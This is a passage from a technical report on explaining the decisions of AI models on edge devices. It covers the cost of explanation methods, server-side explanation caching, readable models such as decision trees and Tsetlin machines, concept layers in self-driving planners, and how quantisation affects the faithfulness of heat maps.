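Petsiuk and colleagues used 8,000 masks per picture for ResNet-50, a common image network, which would take nearly 7 minutes at 50 milliseconds per mask. They also introduced the deletion and insertion scores described earlier. On deletion, where lower is better, RISE scored 0.108, Grad-CAM 0.123 and LIME 0.122. On insertion, where higher is better, RISE scored 0.727, Grad-CAM 0.677 and LIME 0.694. A manufacturer who can compute Grad-CAM would gain little from thousands of extra inferences, so RISE mainly suits people who cannot access the network's internal values. Its maps are sometimes noisy because the masks are random.

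### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision, for example "the pump would have kept running at 71 degrees instead of 78". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions and discussed how they could help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time.

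The search can be quick for a single sensor. If the decision flips only once as the temperature falls, the software can repeatedly halve the range that contains the flip. Ten queries narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width, so checking ten sensors one at a time takes around 5 seconds. Searching for combined changes takes far longer. There may also be several answers. For example, either a lower temperature or a weaker vibration might have kept the pump running.

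Finding a change that would help an inspector is harder with images, because the smallest change that flips an image network's decision is often a faint pattern of noise that people cannot see. The software has to restrict the search to meaningful changes, such as removing a stain, and someone has to define these in advance.

### Cutting the number of queries

Karras, Giannaros and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Gen Explainable AI (XAI) for Federated and Distributed Internet of Things Systems*, searched the literature from 2018 to 2025 and found that studies frequently apply resource-intensive explanation methods to edge hardware without accounting for delay, memory or energy. In the plastics factory, the network takes roughly 120 milliseconds per picture, so 1,000 queries would take about two minutes. The moulding machine would make 96 more parts in that time, and the explanation would use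 as much energy as about 500 ordinary inspections.

The simplest way to reduce the number of queries is to group features. Sorting ten sensors into five pairs reduces the combinations from 1,024 to 32, which take 1.6 seconds. The explanation then cannot distinguish between the two sensors in a pair, but that matters little if a technician would check both anyway. Taking fewer samples also reduces the number of queries, but the explanation can still take longer than the inference itself. In *XAI-on-RAN* (2025), a study of models for mobile networks, SHAP with only 16 samples would have added an estimated 15 milliseconds to a 5-millisecond inference on a graphics card.

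Models built from decision trees allow a much larger reduction in computation. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presents Tree SHAP, an algorithm that passes through each tree while tracking what share of all feature combinations would reach each leaf. Its running time grows with the square of the tree's depth instead of doubling with every feature. For a tree 20 levels deep and 39 features, the factor is 400 instead of 550 billion. The arithmetic is exact, but the software still has to fill in readings for the features that each combination leaves out. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that Tree SHAP has two ways of doing this, which give different results when features are correlated.

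In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) timed Tree SHAP on models that use 39 features per record to detect attacks in the network traffic of connected devices. A random forest averages many deep trees, while XGBoost adds up many shallower ones, each correcting the errors of those before it. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct.

| Model | F1, equal classes | Prediction, one case | Explanation, one case | Explanation per case, batch of 5,000 |
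|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 0.981 | 0.05 ms | 1.3 ms | 1.1 ms |
| XGBoost | 0.984 | 0.27 ms | 3.3 ms | 0.29 ms |
| Random forest | 0.983 | 14 ms | 126 ms | 140 ms |

The three models are nearly equal in accuracy but differ greatly in how long an explanation takes. Tolay emphasises the batch figures, in which XGBoost is 476 times faster than the random forest. A device that handles events as they arrive would be closer to the single-case figures, in which XGBoost is 38 times faster. All the times come from a PC with 32 gigabytes of memory, so a small device would be slower.

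On this traffic, a single decision tree came within 0.003 of the best F1 score. This is also evidence against a broader claim by Karras and colleagues that directly interpretable models, such as decision trees, are not accurate enough for connected devices. However, tree models are much less suited to raw images, so Tree SHAP would not help with the factory's cameras.

For neural networks, engineers can train a second network, an explainer, to output the attributions directly. Jethani and colleagues trained theirs with the same weighted error that Kernel SHAP minimises, so they didn't need exact Shapley values as training examples. On a data-centre graphics card, their explainer took about 2.4 seconds to explain 1,000 pictures, while Kernel SHAP took between 7.5 and 18 hours. Training took between 2.4 and 11.6 hours, and engineers would have to retrain the explainer after each significant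 update to the model. The explainer for pictures was also a ResNet-50, as large as the model it explained. A vehicle computer might hold both networks, but a microcontroller that can barely hold one cannot. The explainer can also make its own mistakes, and its attributions for an unfamiliar picture may be wrong even if the model's decision is right.

A device can also save computation by explaining only some decisions. In Tolay's test set, which had equal numbers of attacks and harmless records, explaining only the alerts halved the computation but covered none of the missed attacks, because the model had classed them all as harmless. Explaining only uncertain cases, those with attack probabilities between 0.40 and 0.60, also left out most of the missed attacks, because the model was usually confident when it was wrong.

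Tolay had to explain every record with an attack probability above 0.0065 to cover about 95% of the attacks that XGBoost missed. This saved 23% of the work. The published percentages imply that about 53% of harmless records crossed that threshold, so a network with almost no attacks would still have to explain about half of its traffic. The explanations would be of little use unless somebody read them. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) explains only alerts, on the grounds that operators cannot act on threats that never reach them. That is sensible for day-to-day work, but an investigator looking into a missed attack would need an explanation for a record that raised no alert.

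Explaining only the rejected parts would still be too slow in the plastics factory. If one part in a hundred is defective, the top camera would reject about 32 parts in every 1,000, or one every 39 seconds. At two minutes per explanation, the backlog would keep growing.

### Sending the work to a nearby server

The device can make the decision and leave a faster server to run the queries needed to explain it. Singh and Roy call their version Explainability-as-a-Service. They evaluated it with 150 factory devices, 80 vehicles and 200 patients under health monitoring.

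The system first looks for a stored explanation it can reuse. It converts the new picture into a list of numbers with CLIP, a network that gives similar pictures similar lists, and searches for the closest stored lists. The server reuses an explanation if the pictures are similar enough, the model made the same prediction for both, the model version is the same and the explanation's stored faithfulness score is high enough. If the model has changed since the explanation was stored, the server compares the model's outputs on 15 altered copies of the new picture with the outputs that the explanation predicts. This check caught 95.5% of the explanations that were no longer valid. If no stored explanation is suitable, the system generates a new one.

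Answering 72% of requests from storage kept the average time at 42 milliseconds instead of 127, but average faithfulness was lower, at 0.923 compared with 0.941 on the device. If newly generated explanations also scored 0.941, the reused ones averaged about 0.916. The loss is small, but the measure, which is one minus the average gap between the model's outputs and the explanation's predictions, is lenient. If the model's score barely changes across the altered copies, an explanation can rate as highly faithful by always predicting that score, whichever features it names.

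The time saved is also hard to interpret. Singh and Roy describe the 127 milliseconds as the time for a LIME explanation, but they say that LIME needs more than 1,000 queries. Each query would then take about an eighth of a millisecond, which is implausible for an image network on a Raspberry Pi. If the device ran that many queries, the server's advantage should be much greater than threefold.

### Do similar inputs deserve the same explanation?

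Singh and Roy justify reuse by assuming that identical inputs should have the same explanation, but their system also reuses explanations for inputs that are merely similar. Two plastic parts might differ only in that one lacks a pin on the left and the other lacks a pin on the right. CLIP could well place them close together, and the model would reject both. If the system reused the first part's heat map for the second, the inspector would look on the wrong side. The 15-query check would not prevent this, because the server runs it only when the model version has changed.

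Tolay provides a more direct test, on network traffic instead of pictures. Tolay changed nine traffic measurements by about 1% of their usual spread and kept only cases in which the prediction stayed the same and the attack probability moved by no more than 0.05. For XGBoost, the median result was that one of the five most important features was replaced by another. The random forest and the single tree usually kept all five. The overall pattern of attributions stayed very similar for all three models, so reusing an explanation may be good enough for a rough account of what mattered. Reuse is riskier when a technician works through a short list of causes. A cache would also often match inputs that differ by more than Tolay's did.

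A safer system would run the 15 queries for every reused explanation, preferably altering the regions that the explanation highlights. This would still take far fewer queries than generating a new LIME explanation.

### What the owner gives up

The service also assumes that devices can reach a server. When Singh and Roy varied the network delay by 30%, responses took 16% to 49% longer. Losing the connection is a bigger problem, but because the decision is made on the device, an outage only delays the explanation, provided that the device keeps the input until the connection returns. That delay may be acceptable for a rejected part, which can wait in a bin, but not for a driver who wants to know within a second why the car is braking. The service also needs two to four hours to build up a useful store, and devices with less than a gigabyte of memory may struggle to run its software. This rules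 out microcontrollers, the devices that most need outside help.

Generating explanations on a server also reduces privacy. To explain a decision with LIME or SHAP, the server must run the model on altered copies of the input, so it needs the original picture or sensor readings. A household camera that keeps its pictures private during normal use would have to send them out whenever someone asked for an explanation. Singh and Roy warn that stored explanations can themselves reveal sensitive information and suggest encrypting them. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the data, but the server's operator must still be able to process it. A factory that runs the server on its own premises avoids most of this problem, while a household usually has to rely on the manufacturer.

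The owner also loses an independent account of the decision. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. A dishonest service can do the same. It decides using a forbidden feature, builds a second model that reaches the same decision for this person without that feature, and then explains the second model. The person can confirm that the stated facts are true and fit the decision, but not that they caused it. Le Merrer and Trédan proved that a single explanation cannot expose the deception, and found that the chance of catching a contradiction between several explanations was low in practical settings.

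A service that makes and explains decisions remotely can give false explanations. A manufacturer that explains its devices' decisions from its own server can do the same, and has a motive to if a device has caused damage. Even if the manufacturer is honest, the server may explain a copy of the model that differs slightly from the one on the device.

The owner can check the device by querying it directly. For example, a factory technician can photograph a rejected part, cover one area at a time and run each version through the camera. LIME works even if the device reveals only "pass" or "reject", though it then needs more queries to show small effects. Two minutes is far too long to spend on every part on the line, but it is reasonable for investigating a single disputed rejection.

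## Models that decide through readable steps

Designers can sometimes choose a model whose steps a person can follow, instead of probing a network from outside. The steps then serve as the explanation. Such models work best with a few sensor measurements. For harder tasks such as driving, researchers have tried a compromise in which a neural network must pass its decision through a layer of named concepts.

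### A decision tree inside a sensor

A decision tree compares measurements with thresholds, one at a time. Each result determines the next comparison, until the path ends in a leaf, which gives the answer. Trees can be small enough to run inside a motion sensor, before the data reach a microcontroller. STMicroelectronics' *LSM6DSV80X* (2025) describes one such sensor, which collects up to 255 readings, computes statistics such as their mean or variance, and runs the tree on those statistics. The sensor can hold eight trees with a total of 256 nodes, and it can let the main processor sleep until a result changes.

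A vibration monitor published by STMicroelectronics (2020) is about as small as a useful tree can be. Every 0.6 seconds, the sensor collects 18 readings of acceleration along three axes and computes a squared length for each:

V² = x² + y² + z²

This value does not depend on which way up the sensor is. The sensor then subtracts the smallest of the 18 values from the largest to get the peak-to-peak value, p. Two comparisons sort p into three classes. With made-up thresholds of 0.1 and 0.8, the tree would be:

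1. If p is at most 0.1, there is no vibration.
2. Otherwise, if p is at most 0.8, the vibration is low.
3. Otherwise, the vibration is high.

A sensor at rest measures only gravity, so V² stays near 1 and p near 0. On a running pump, V² might vary between 0.7 and 1.3, so p is 0.6 and the tree classifies the vibration as low. The full reason is that 0.6 is above 0.1 but not above 0.8. The tree also provides a counterfactual without any search, since a p above 0.8 would have counted as high. Written out like this, the tree is also a rule list, an ordered set of rules in which the first one that applies gives the result.

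An engineer can also set the LSM6DSV80X to store each statistic at the end of its window and each changed result with a time stamp. For the vibration monitor, anyone who knows the thresholds could reconstruct the decision from one stored number per window.

A readable decision tree can still be wrong. STMicroelectronics' *How to implement an air blower state recognition with IIS2DULPX* (2025) shows how to train a tree to detect whether a blower is off, running slowly, running fast, or running fast with a clogged inlet. For simplicity, the tutorial uses one recording per state. The tree could therefore classify a blower as clogged based on any difference between the two fast recordings, such as a shifted cable. An engineer reading the threshold could not tell from it what had caused the vibration.

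The way the sensor is mounted matters too. In *How to monitor and classify fan coil systems with STWIN.box*, Ferraina reports 99.35% accuracy for a decision tree that sorts a fan's vibration into three classes. The maker ran the test itself with about 740 seconds of training data, and Ferraina doesn't mention separate test recordings. Users must fix the board firmly to the front of the fan in a set orientation. If the board comes loose, the tree applies the same thresholds to a different vibration, but its stated reason looks just as clear as before.

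### Trees and networks on the same machine

*A Multimodal TinyML-Based Predictive Maintenance Architecture for Industrial IoT* compares several fault detectors on a bench grinder. The researchers screwed weights into a disk on the grinder to unbalance it, recorded the vibration, and computed ten statistics for every six seconds of recording. The detectors learned only from healthy recordings and had to flag anything unusual.

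One model was an isolation forest, a set of trees that split the data at random. Unusual readings tend to end up alone after fewer splits, so needing few splits counts as a sign of a fault. Another was an autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reproduce healthy readings and raises an alarm when it reproduces a new one badly. The forest reached an F1 of 0.988 and an eight-bit version of the autoencoder reached 0.981, a difference well within the margin of error. On a microcontroller, the forest took 32 microseconds per decision and the autoencoder took 254, but the forest needed 2.4 times as much storage. The forest's F1 comes from a version with 100 trees, but its speed and storage figures come from a reduced version with six.

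The forest is also less readable than its simple comparisons suggest. Because the splits are random, a path such as "variance above 0.3, then mean below 1.1" shows only how quickly the forest separated this reading from the others, not that either value is a symptom of a fault. The statistics also reflect the machine's motion only indirectly. The grinder turns about 49 times a second, and an unbalanced disk makes it vibrate at that rate, but the sensor delivers only ten readings a second, too few to show this vibration.

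After the researchers remounted the sensor, the unchanged autoencoder still caught every fault but also flagged 99% of healthy readings. Rescaling its inputs and adjusting its alarm threshold brought F1 back to 0.975. A decision tree with fixed thresholds would probably have raised similar false alarms, but a technician could have seen which threshold the healthy readings were now crossing.

Small trees can also miss faults that depend on the situation, such as vibration that is normal while a motor starts but not an hour later. In *Lightweight Signal Processing and Edge AI for Real-Time Anomaly Detection* (2025), a decision tree was very fast and light but caught fewer of these contextual anomalies than neural models. The data were synthetic, so the size of the gap on real machines is uncertain.

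### Voting with logical clauses

A Tsetlin machine makes decisions by a vote among short logical statements. It first turns each measurement into yes-or-no conditions, such as "p is above 0.8". It then combines conditions, or their opposites, into clauses, each of which is true only if all its conditions hold. Half the clauses for a class vote for it and half vote against it. *Scalable Bayesian Network Structure Learning Using Tsetlin Machine* (2025) gives the total as:

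s(x) = Σ C⁺(x) − Σ C⁻(x)

C⁺ and C⁻ are the clauses for and against, each worth 1 if true and 0 if false. With a single class, the answer is yes if s is zero or more. With several classes, the model chooses the one with the highest total.

Suppose a pump monitor uses four clauses to detect a fault. "Strong vibration and not starting up" and "strong vibration and hot" each add 1 to the total when true, while "starting up" and "no strong vibration" each subtract 1. If a cool pump vibrates strongly in normal running, only the first clause is true, so the total is 1 and the monitor reports a fault. If the same pump vibrates strongly while starting up, only "starting up" is true, so the total is −1 and the monitor does not report a fault. A technician can check both results by hand.

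The machine learns its clauses by keeping a counter for every possible condition in each clause and including a condition when its counter passes a midpoint. When a clause is true for a training example and votes the right way, training tends to raise the counters of conditions that hold in that example and lower the others. When a clause votes the wrong way, training raises the counters of conditions that do not hold, because including one of them would have kept the clause from voting.

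In *ETHEREAL*, Duan, Shafik and Yakovlev (2025) found that the same condition often appears in clauses on both sides of the vote, where its effects largely cancel out. In a test with handwritten digits, many of these conditions concerned pixels near the edge of the picture, which hardly differ between digits. Their method periodically removes such conditions during training and lets later training restore any that prove useful. This saves memory and helps readers, who might otherwise see an edge pixel in a clause and conclude that it mattered.

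Duan and colleagues compared their compressed Tsetlin machine with a random forest and a binarised neural network, whose weights and signals have only two possible values. All three ran on an STM32 microcontroller. The results for two of the eight datasets show how much depends on the task:

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Memory | Energy per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in electric drives, 11 classes | Random forest | 88.9% | 1,928 kB | 7.8 mJ |
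| | Binarised network | 56.8% | 2,203 kB | 353.8 mJ |
| | Tsetlin machine | 85.1% | 1,214 kB | 238.4 mJ |
| Breast lesions, 2 classes | Random forest | 83.9% | 114 kB | 3.3 mJ |
| | Binarised network | 82.4% | 44 kB | 37.6 mJ |
| | Tsetlin machine | 83.9% | 17 kB | 2.8 mJ |

The forest used the least energy on every dataset except the breast lesions, while the Tsetlin machine needed less memory than the forest on seven of the eight. The binarised network that the Tsetlin machine beat had only one hidden layer, so that result is weak evidence of how a Tsetlin machine would compare with the convolutional networks that cameras use.

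The energy figures also depend on how the program is written. Duan and colleagues used MicroPython, a version of Python for microcontrollers that usually runs slower than compiled code. *Fast and Compact Tsetlin Machine Inference on CPUs Using Instruction-Level Optimization* (2025) describes code that processes many conditions at once and stops early when it can. On simulated ARM processors, the code cut inference time by up to 96.71%. If the drive model's energy use fell by the same share, the model would use about 7.8 millijoules, the same as the forest.

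Gupta, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Energy Reduced RISC-V Instruction Subset Processor for Tsetlin Machine Inference*, removed the instructions that a Tsetlin machine does not need from a processor design and tested the result in simulation. They report that energy use fell by a factor of 29.7 on average. The trimmed processor accounts for a factor of only about 1.2, because it draws 0.135 watts instead of 0.138 and completes a clock cycle in 12 nanoseconds instead of 14. Most of the rest must come from the choice of model and from code that skips unused conditions. With 300 clauses per class, the Tsetlin machine was more accurate than a binarised network on five of six datasets.

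### When a readable model grows too large

Following one decision by a tree or Tsetlin machine is much easier than understanding the whole model, though researchers often call these models interpretable whatever their size. A balanced tree with 255 nodes, about the most that the STMicroelectronics sensor can hold, reaches any result in eight comparisons, which a technician can follow in a minute. But the technician would have to study all 256 paths to know how the sensor will behave in general.

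A forest makes even a single decision hard to follow. Duan and colleagues used one with 30 trees for the drive data, each up to 16 levels deep, so one decision can involve 480 comparisons and a vote. *Boosted Trees on a Diet* (2025) presents a way to compress sets of trees to fit on boards with as little as 32 kilobytes of working memory. The compressed model isn't necessarily easier to understand, because its answer still comes from adding the outputs of many trees.

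Tsetlin machines vary just as widely. The breast lesion model has 100 clauses averaging 1.67 conditions each, or 167 conditions in all, which would fit on a page or two. The drive model has 3,300 clauses averaging 8.58 conditions each, or about 28,000 in all. Only the clauses that are true count in a given decision, but a technician who wanted to know why the model chose one fault over another would still have to compare up to 600 clauses from the two classes.

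Designers can sometimes make a model much smaller with little loss of accuracy. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, a Tsetlin machine that identified gases was 72.9% accurate with 50 clauses per class, 85.0% with 100 and 86.9% with 300, so tripling the clauses from 100 to 300 added less than two percentage points. On a gesture dataset, accuracy kept rising, from 64.2% with 50 clauses to 75.9% with 300, so a smaller model would have lost more accuracy. Designers can also shorten the clauses. *Building Concise Logical Patterns by Constraining Tsetlin Machine Clause Size* (2023) reports the same or better accuracy when training limits their length.

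A useful test of a model's readability is whether the person who has to act on its result can work out, in the time available, what it would do with a new reading. Counting nodes or clauses is less useful because no number marks the point at which a model stops being readable. Neither Duan and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues tried this test with readers. The two-node vibration monitor would surely pass and the 3,300-clause drive model would surely fail, but the many models in between need testing.

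### Named concepts inside a neural network

Trees and clauses need meaningful measurements as inputs, and a single pixel means very little. A neural network can supply these measurements through a concept layer, in which engineers train each unit to stand for a named concept. The decision must pass through this layer. In the plastics factory, the units could stand for "missing pin" and "stain", and a simple final rule could reject a part if either value was high. People could then read how a stain led to the rejection, though not how the network detected it.

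Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, added such a layer to the software that plans a car's path. The researchers, from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional, call the system the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. *Nature* published the work in September 2026, but the detailed results here come from the 2024 preprint.

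The planner does not work from camera images directly. Other software first produces a description of the scene, s, which includes the road users, the map and the route. A scene encoder turns this description into a list of numbers, h, while a trajectory generator proposes several candidate paths, τ₁ to τₖ. Another network, E, combines h with each path. In the original planner, a final layer, R, gave each combination a reward:

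rᵢ = R(E(h, τᵢ))

A higher reward meant that the path was more like what a human driver would do, and the car took the path with the highest reward. The planner had learned this from 80 hours of expert driving. CW-Net replaces R with a concept classifier, C, and a new reward layer, R′:

cᵢ = C(E(h, τᵢ))

r′ᵢ = R′(cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is a list of probabilities for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle", "close to another vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and it is the only input to the new reward layer. Kenny and colleagues left the rest of the planner unchanged. They trained the classifier on labelled scenes while training the reward layer to choose the same paths as the original planner. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* puts the training data at 130 million scenes. A screen in the car shows the probabilities for the chosen path. The planner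 has to compute these probabilities anyway, so the explanation takes no extra inference.

The concept layer hardly changed the driving. Kenny and colleagues tested the planner on nuPlan, a driving benchmark, in simulations where the car followed the paths it chose. The original planner was competitive with the best entries, though somewhat weak at starting from a stop. Adding CW-Net changed every measure by less than 1%.

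The concepts themselves were much less reliable. On scenes not used in training, the classifier had a mean accuracy of 54%, a recall of 77% and a precision of 23%. It therefore recognised a concept in about three quarters of the scenes where the concept applied, but was wrong about three quarters of the times it reported one. A wrong concept can still be the real cause of a decision. If the planner mistakes an empty road for one with a stopped vehicle and brakes, "approaching stopped vehicle" correctly explains why the car braked, even though no vehicle was there.

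### Three cases on the test track

Kenny and colleagues then installed CW-Net in a real car and tested it on a closed course and a private lot. The car steered itself while an experienced safety driver watched the road and the screen, ready to take over. Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer who co-wrote the study, says in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the planner was an earlier experimental version with notable gaps, and that the team hoped CW-Net could help explain those gaps. Tomov adds that the team also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas.

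In one test, the car kept stopping just before a zone where passengers get in and out. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the screen showed a high probability for "close to another vehicle", and cars were parked nearby. When the driver moved the car further from them, the probability fell and the car set off again. This fits the explanation, but moving the car may also have changed its position relative to the zone. The test also used a variant of CW-Net in which the concepts ran alongside the original planner and did not steer the car so, unlike the standard version, its design could not guarantee that the concept caused the stop.

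In another, the car braked beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the screen showed a spike in "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place, with nearly the same pattern of speed and concept probability, which ruled out the cone as the cause. The test did not show why the planner behaved as if there were a stopped vehicle, and Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net cannot show why it recognises a concept.

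In the last case, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver gradually became more cautious and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis showed that this caution was wise. The perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked the inputs needed to account for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate, rule-based safety system had stopped the car.

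The screen did not explain why the car stopped, because the system that stopped it was outside the planner that CW-Net explains. It was useful only if the driver noticed what was missing from it. Even then, a low value was ambiguous, because with a classifier this unreliable, the planner could have been responding to the cyclist through some other unit. It took the later analysis to determine whether it was.

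All three cases show that a screen of concepts can help people find faults in a planner, but not how often it would. Kenny and colleagues chose notable situations in which the driver's first guess was wrong, so the explanation always had something to correct. They do not report how often the driver was right and the screen indicated otherwise. The preprint also describes the reactions of only one safety driver, who might have become more careful around the cyclist just from seeing several tests.

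### The online study

To test the effect on more people, Kenny and colleagues recruited 120 participants online, who watched clips recreating the three situations but did not control a car. One group saw the CW-Net explanation and the other saw a generic explanation, so that both had extra information to take in. Everyone then rated how strongly they agreed with the driver's mistaken first idea, for example that the cone had made the car stop.

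The average rating was 3.37 with the CW-Net explanation and 5.46 without it, a difference of 1.58 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of this kind. The explanations therefore changed what people believed about the car. But the driver's idea was wrong in every situation, so a participant who believed whatever the screen showed would have done as well as one who weighed it carefully.

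Kenny and colleagues dropped a fourth situation because the concept turned out not to cause the car's behaviour, but participants' ratings had shifted there too. People seem to have found the explanation convincing whether or not it was correct. With a precision of 23%, the screen would often misinform drivers about the road, so they would need to be able to doubt it.

MIT News reports that in larger online studies, which used scenes recorded in Las Vegas, the explanations also made people better at predicting what the car would do. Predicting the car's behavior is closer to what a driver needs than disagreeing with a mistaken idea. But a driver also has to act in time. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet shown that the information arrives early enough for someone to intervene reliably.

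### What a concept's name can hide

Tomov calls CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the planner acts only on the concepts, whereas a model's written reasons may not match what it computed. For the standard version, the claim is true of the numbers in the concept layer. It is less certain for the names given to those numbers, because a unit can carry information that its name does not cover.

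CW-Net's design makes this hard to avoid. All the candidate paths belong to the same scene, so if "approaching stopped vehicle" described only the scene, it would have the same value for every path. If every concept did this, all the paths would get the same reward, and the planner could not choose between them. The values must therefore differ between paths. Some differences make sense, since one path may pass closer to a parked car than another. But the training labels describe types of scene, not how much a concept should change when the car brakes harder. Because the team trained the classifier and the reward layer together, the classifier could learn whatever differences helped the reward layer copy the original planner.

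Suppose the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" is 0.70 for a path that brakes gently and 0.74 for one that brakes hard, and the reward is ten times that value. The rewards are 7.0 and 7.4, so the car brakes hard. The driver sees 74% on the screen and takes it to mean that the car is fairly sure there is a stopped vehicle ahead. But the car chose between the paths based on the difference of four percentage points, which reflects how hard it would brake. The driver cannot see this difference because the screen does not show the values for the rejected path.

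The test results also suggest that the reward layer used more information than the concept names describe. The classifier was right only 54% of the time, yet the car drove almost exactly as before. The preprint lists a "ranker accuracy" of 0.94 to 0.95, apparently the share of cases in which CW-Net agreed with the original planner. If the reward layer had used only what the names describe, so many wrong concepts should have changed the driving more. This is not proof, because some concepts may hardly affect the driving.

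Engineers could round each concept to yes or no before passing it on, which would remove the small differences, but many paths would then tie. They could also finish training the classifier before training the reward layer. Nothing in training would then push the classifier to encode extra information, though some might still get through by accident.

Developers can test whether a concept affects the finished system's decision by setting the concept to zero by hand and running the planner again. To test whether the concept's name fits, they would have to change something the name should not cover, such as the width of the lane, and check that the concept's value stays the same.

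## Whether an explanation matches what the device computed

An explanation can make sense to the person reading it and still be wrong about why the device made its decision. Suppose the camera in the plastics factory rejects a part because of a shadow on the belt, but its heat map highlights the edge of the part, where a pin is missing. The inspector sees the missing pin, accepts the map and concludes that the camera works. Researchers would call this map plausible but not faithful. Studying the map longer would not expose the error, because the inspector can compare it only with what a person would have noticed. Testing faithfulness requires changing the model, the input or the explanation and checking whether the rest responds as it should.

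### Scrambling the weights

In the best-known test of this kind, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced an image network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and recomputed the heat maps after each step. A network with random weights cannot recognise anything, so a map that reflects what the network has learned should change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same until the randomisation reached the lowest layers. The guided backpropagation maps mostly traced the outlines of objects, as a simple edge detector would, which helps explain why they had looked so convincing.

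Later work showed that passing the test is only weak evidence that a map is right, though failing it is still a useful warning. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the choice of pictures affected the results, since a method may highlight the same object before and after scrambling because the picture contains little else to highlight. Binder and colleagues (2023) found that strong signals in the lower layers tend to stay strong when the layers above them are random, so even a good map may change only moderately. They also showed that maps of meaningless noise do well on the test, because noise looks different every time.

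### What compression does to a heat map

Every maker who compresses a network for a small device also alters its weights, though far more gently. The predicted class can survive this while the reasons change. Suppose a network detects missing pins from two signs that almost always occur together, the empty hole and the shadow beside it:

score = 0.4 · hole + 0.6 · shadow

If both signs are present, each counts as 1 and the score is 1.0. Quantisation that allows only multiples of 0.5 rounds both weights to 0.5. The score is still 1.0, but each sign now contributes half of it. Pruning, which deletes small weights, might remove the hole from the formula, and retraining could then raise the shadow's weight to 1.0. The network would keep rejecting the same parts until someone moved the lamp and changed the shadow.

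In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) measured how much quantisation changes heat maps. They trained five image networks on two tasks, telling pizza from steak and motorbikes from bicycles, and stored the weights in eight or four bits instead of 32. They did not test pruning. The table shows the average correlation between the heat maps before and after quantisation, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation.

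| Network | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The two networks designed for small devices, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, changed the most. Rabbi and colleagues also compared the most important fifth of each picture before and after, dividing the area the two selections share by the total area they cover. Two random selections would score about 0.11. EfficientNet-B0 with LIME scored 0.14 at eight bits, so the important regions overlapped only slightly more than they would by chance.

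The LIME figures probably overstate how much quantisation changes the explanations. Two LIME runs on the same network can differ, and the study does not measure by how much, so some of the change may be noise. LIME also explained MobileNetV2 poorly even before quantisation, when its deletion and insertion scores were only 0.06 apart, compared with 0.31 for Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM figures are more dependable and still show a clear change.

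The study's title also slightly overstates its findings. Rabbi and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as marginal without giving figures, but for one of their example pictures, EfficientNet-B0's confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.54 at eight bits, which is close to guessing when there are only two classes. The researchers rounded only the weights and ran no tests on edge hardware. The effect could be larger on a real device, because software for microcontrollers usually also rounds the values passed between layers.

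After quantisation, the deletion and insertion scores stayed close to their earlier levels for most combinations of network and method, so the new maps described the compressed model roughly as well as the old maps had described the original. Quantisation had changed what the network relied on, but a map computed from the compressed model can still show what it relies on now.

No simple rule seems to predict the effect of quantization. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) counts the units that contributed strongly to language models' answers to yes-or-no questions. Reducing precision from 16 bits to eight raised the count from 966 to 1,154 in Phi-2, a small model, and lowered it from 4,111 to 3,878 in Qwen-7B, a larger one.

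### Explaining a different copy of the model

A manufacturer may keep the full-precision model on a server and use it to explain decisions that the compressed model made on the device. The table above shows how much the two models' explanations could differ. For EfficientNet-B0, the server model's Grad-CAM map would have a correlation of only 0.67 with the compressed model's map.

The mismatch is worst in the cases most likely to cause a dispute. Rabbi and colleagues separately examined pictures that the original network classified correctly and the quantised one got wrong. At eight bits, the average correlation between the two Grad-CAM maps was negative for every network, ranging from −0.63 to −0.05 on the food pictures. This may be partly because the two maps explain different classes. Even so, a customer who complained about such an error would receive a map from the original network,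 which had classified the picture correctly.

When cameras in a fleet run different versions of a model, an explanation generated for one camera may be wrong for another. For ResNet18, the correlation between the explanation maps of the eight-bit and four-bit versions was 0.70 with Grad-CAM and 0.56 with LIME.

An explanation can also differ from what the device computed when a second network imitates the explanation method. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (Ye, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving planner that outputs a path and a score for each of six rules, such as avoiding collisions and keeping to the speed limit. Each score is meant to be the size of a gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the path would affect the violation of that rule. Computing six gradients for every plan takes too long, so a small network learns to estimate them.

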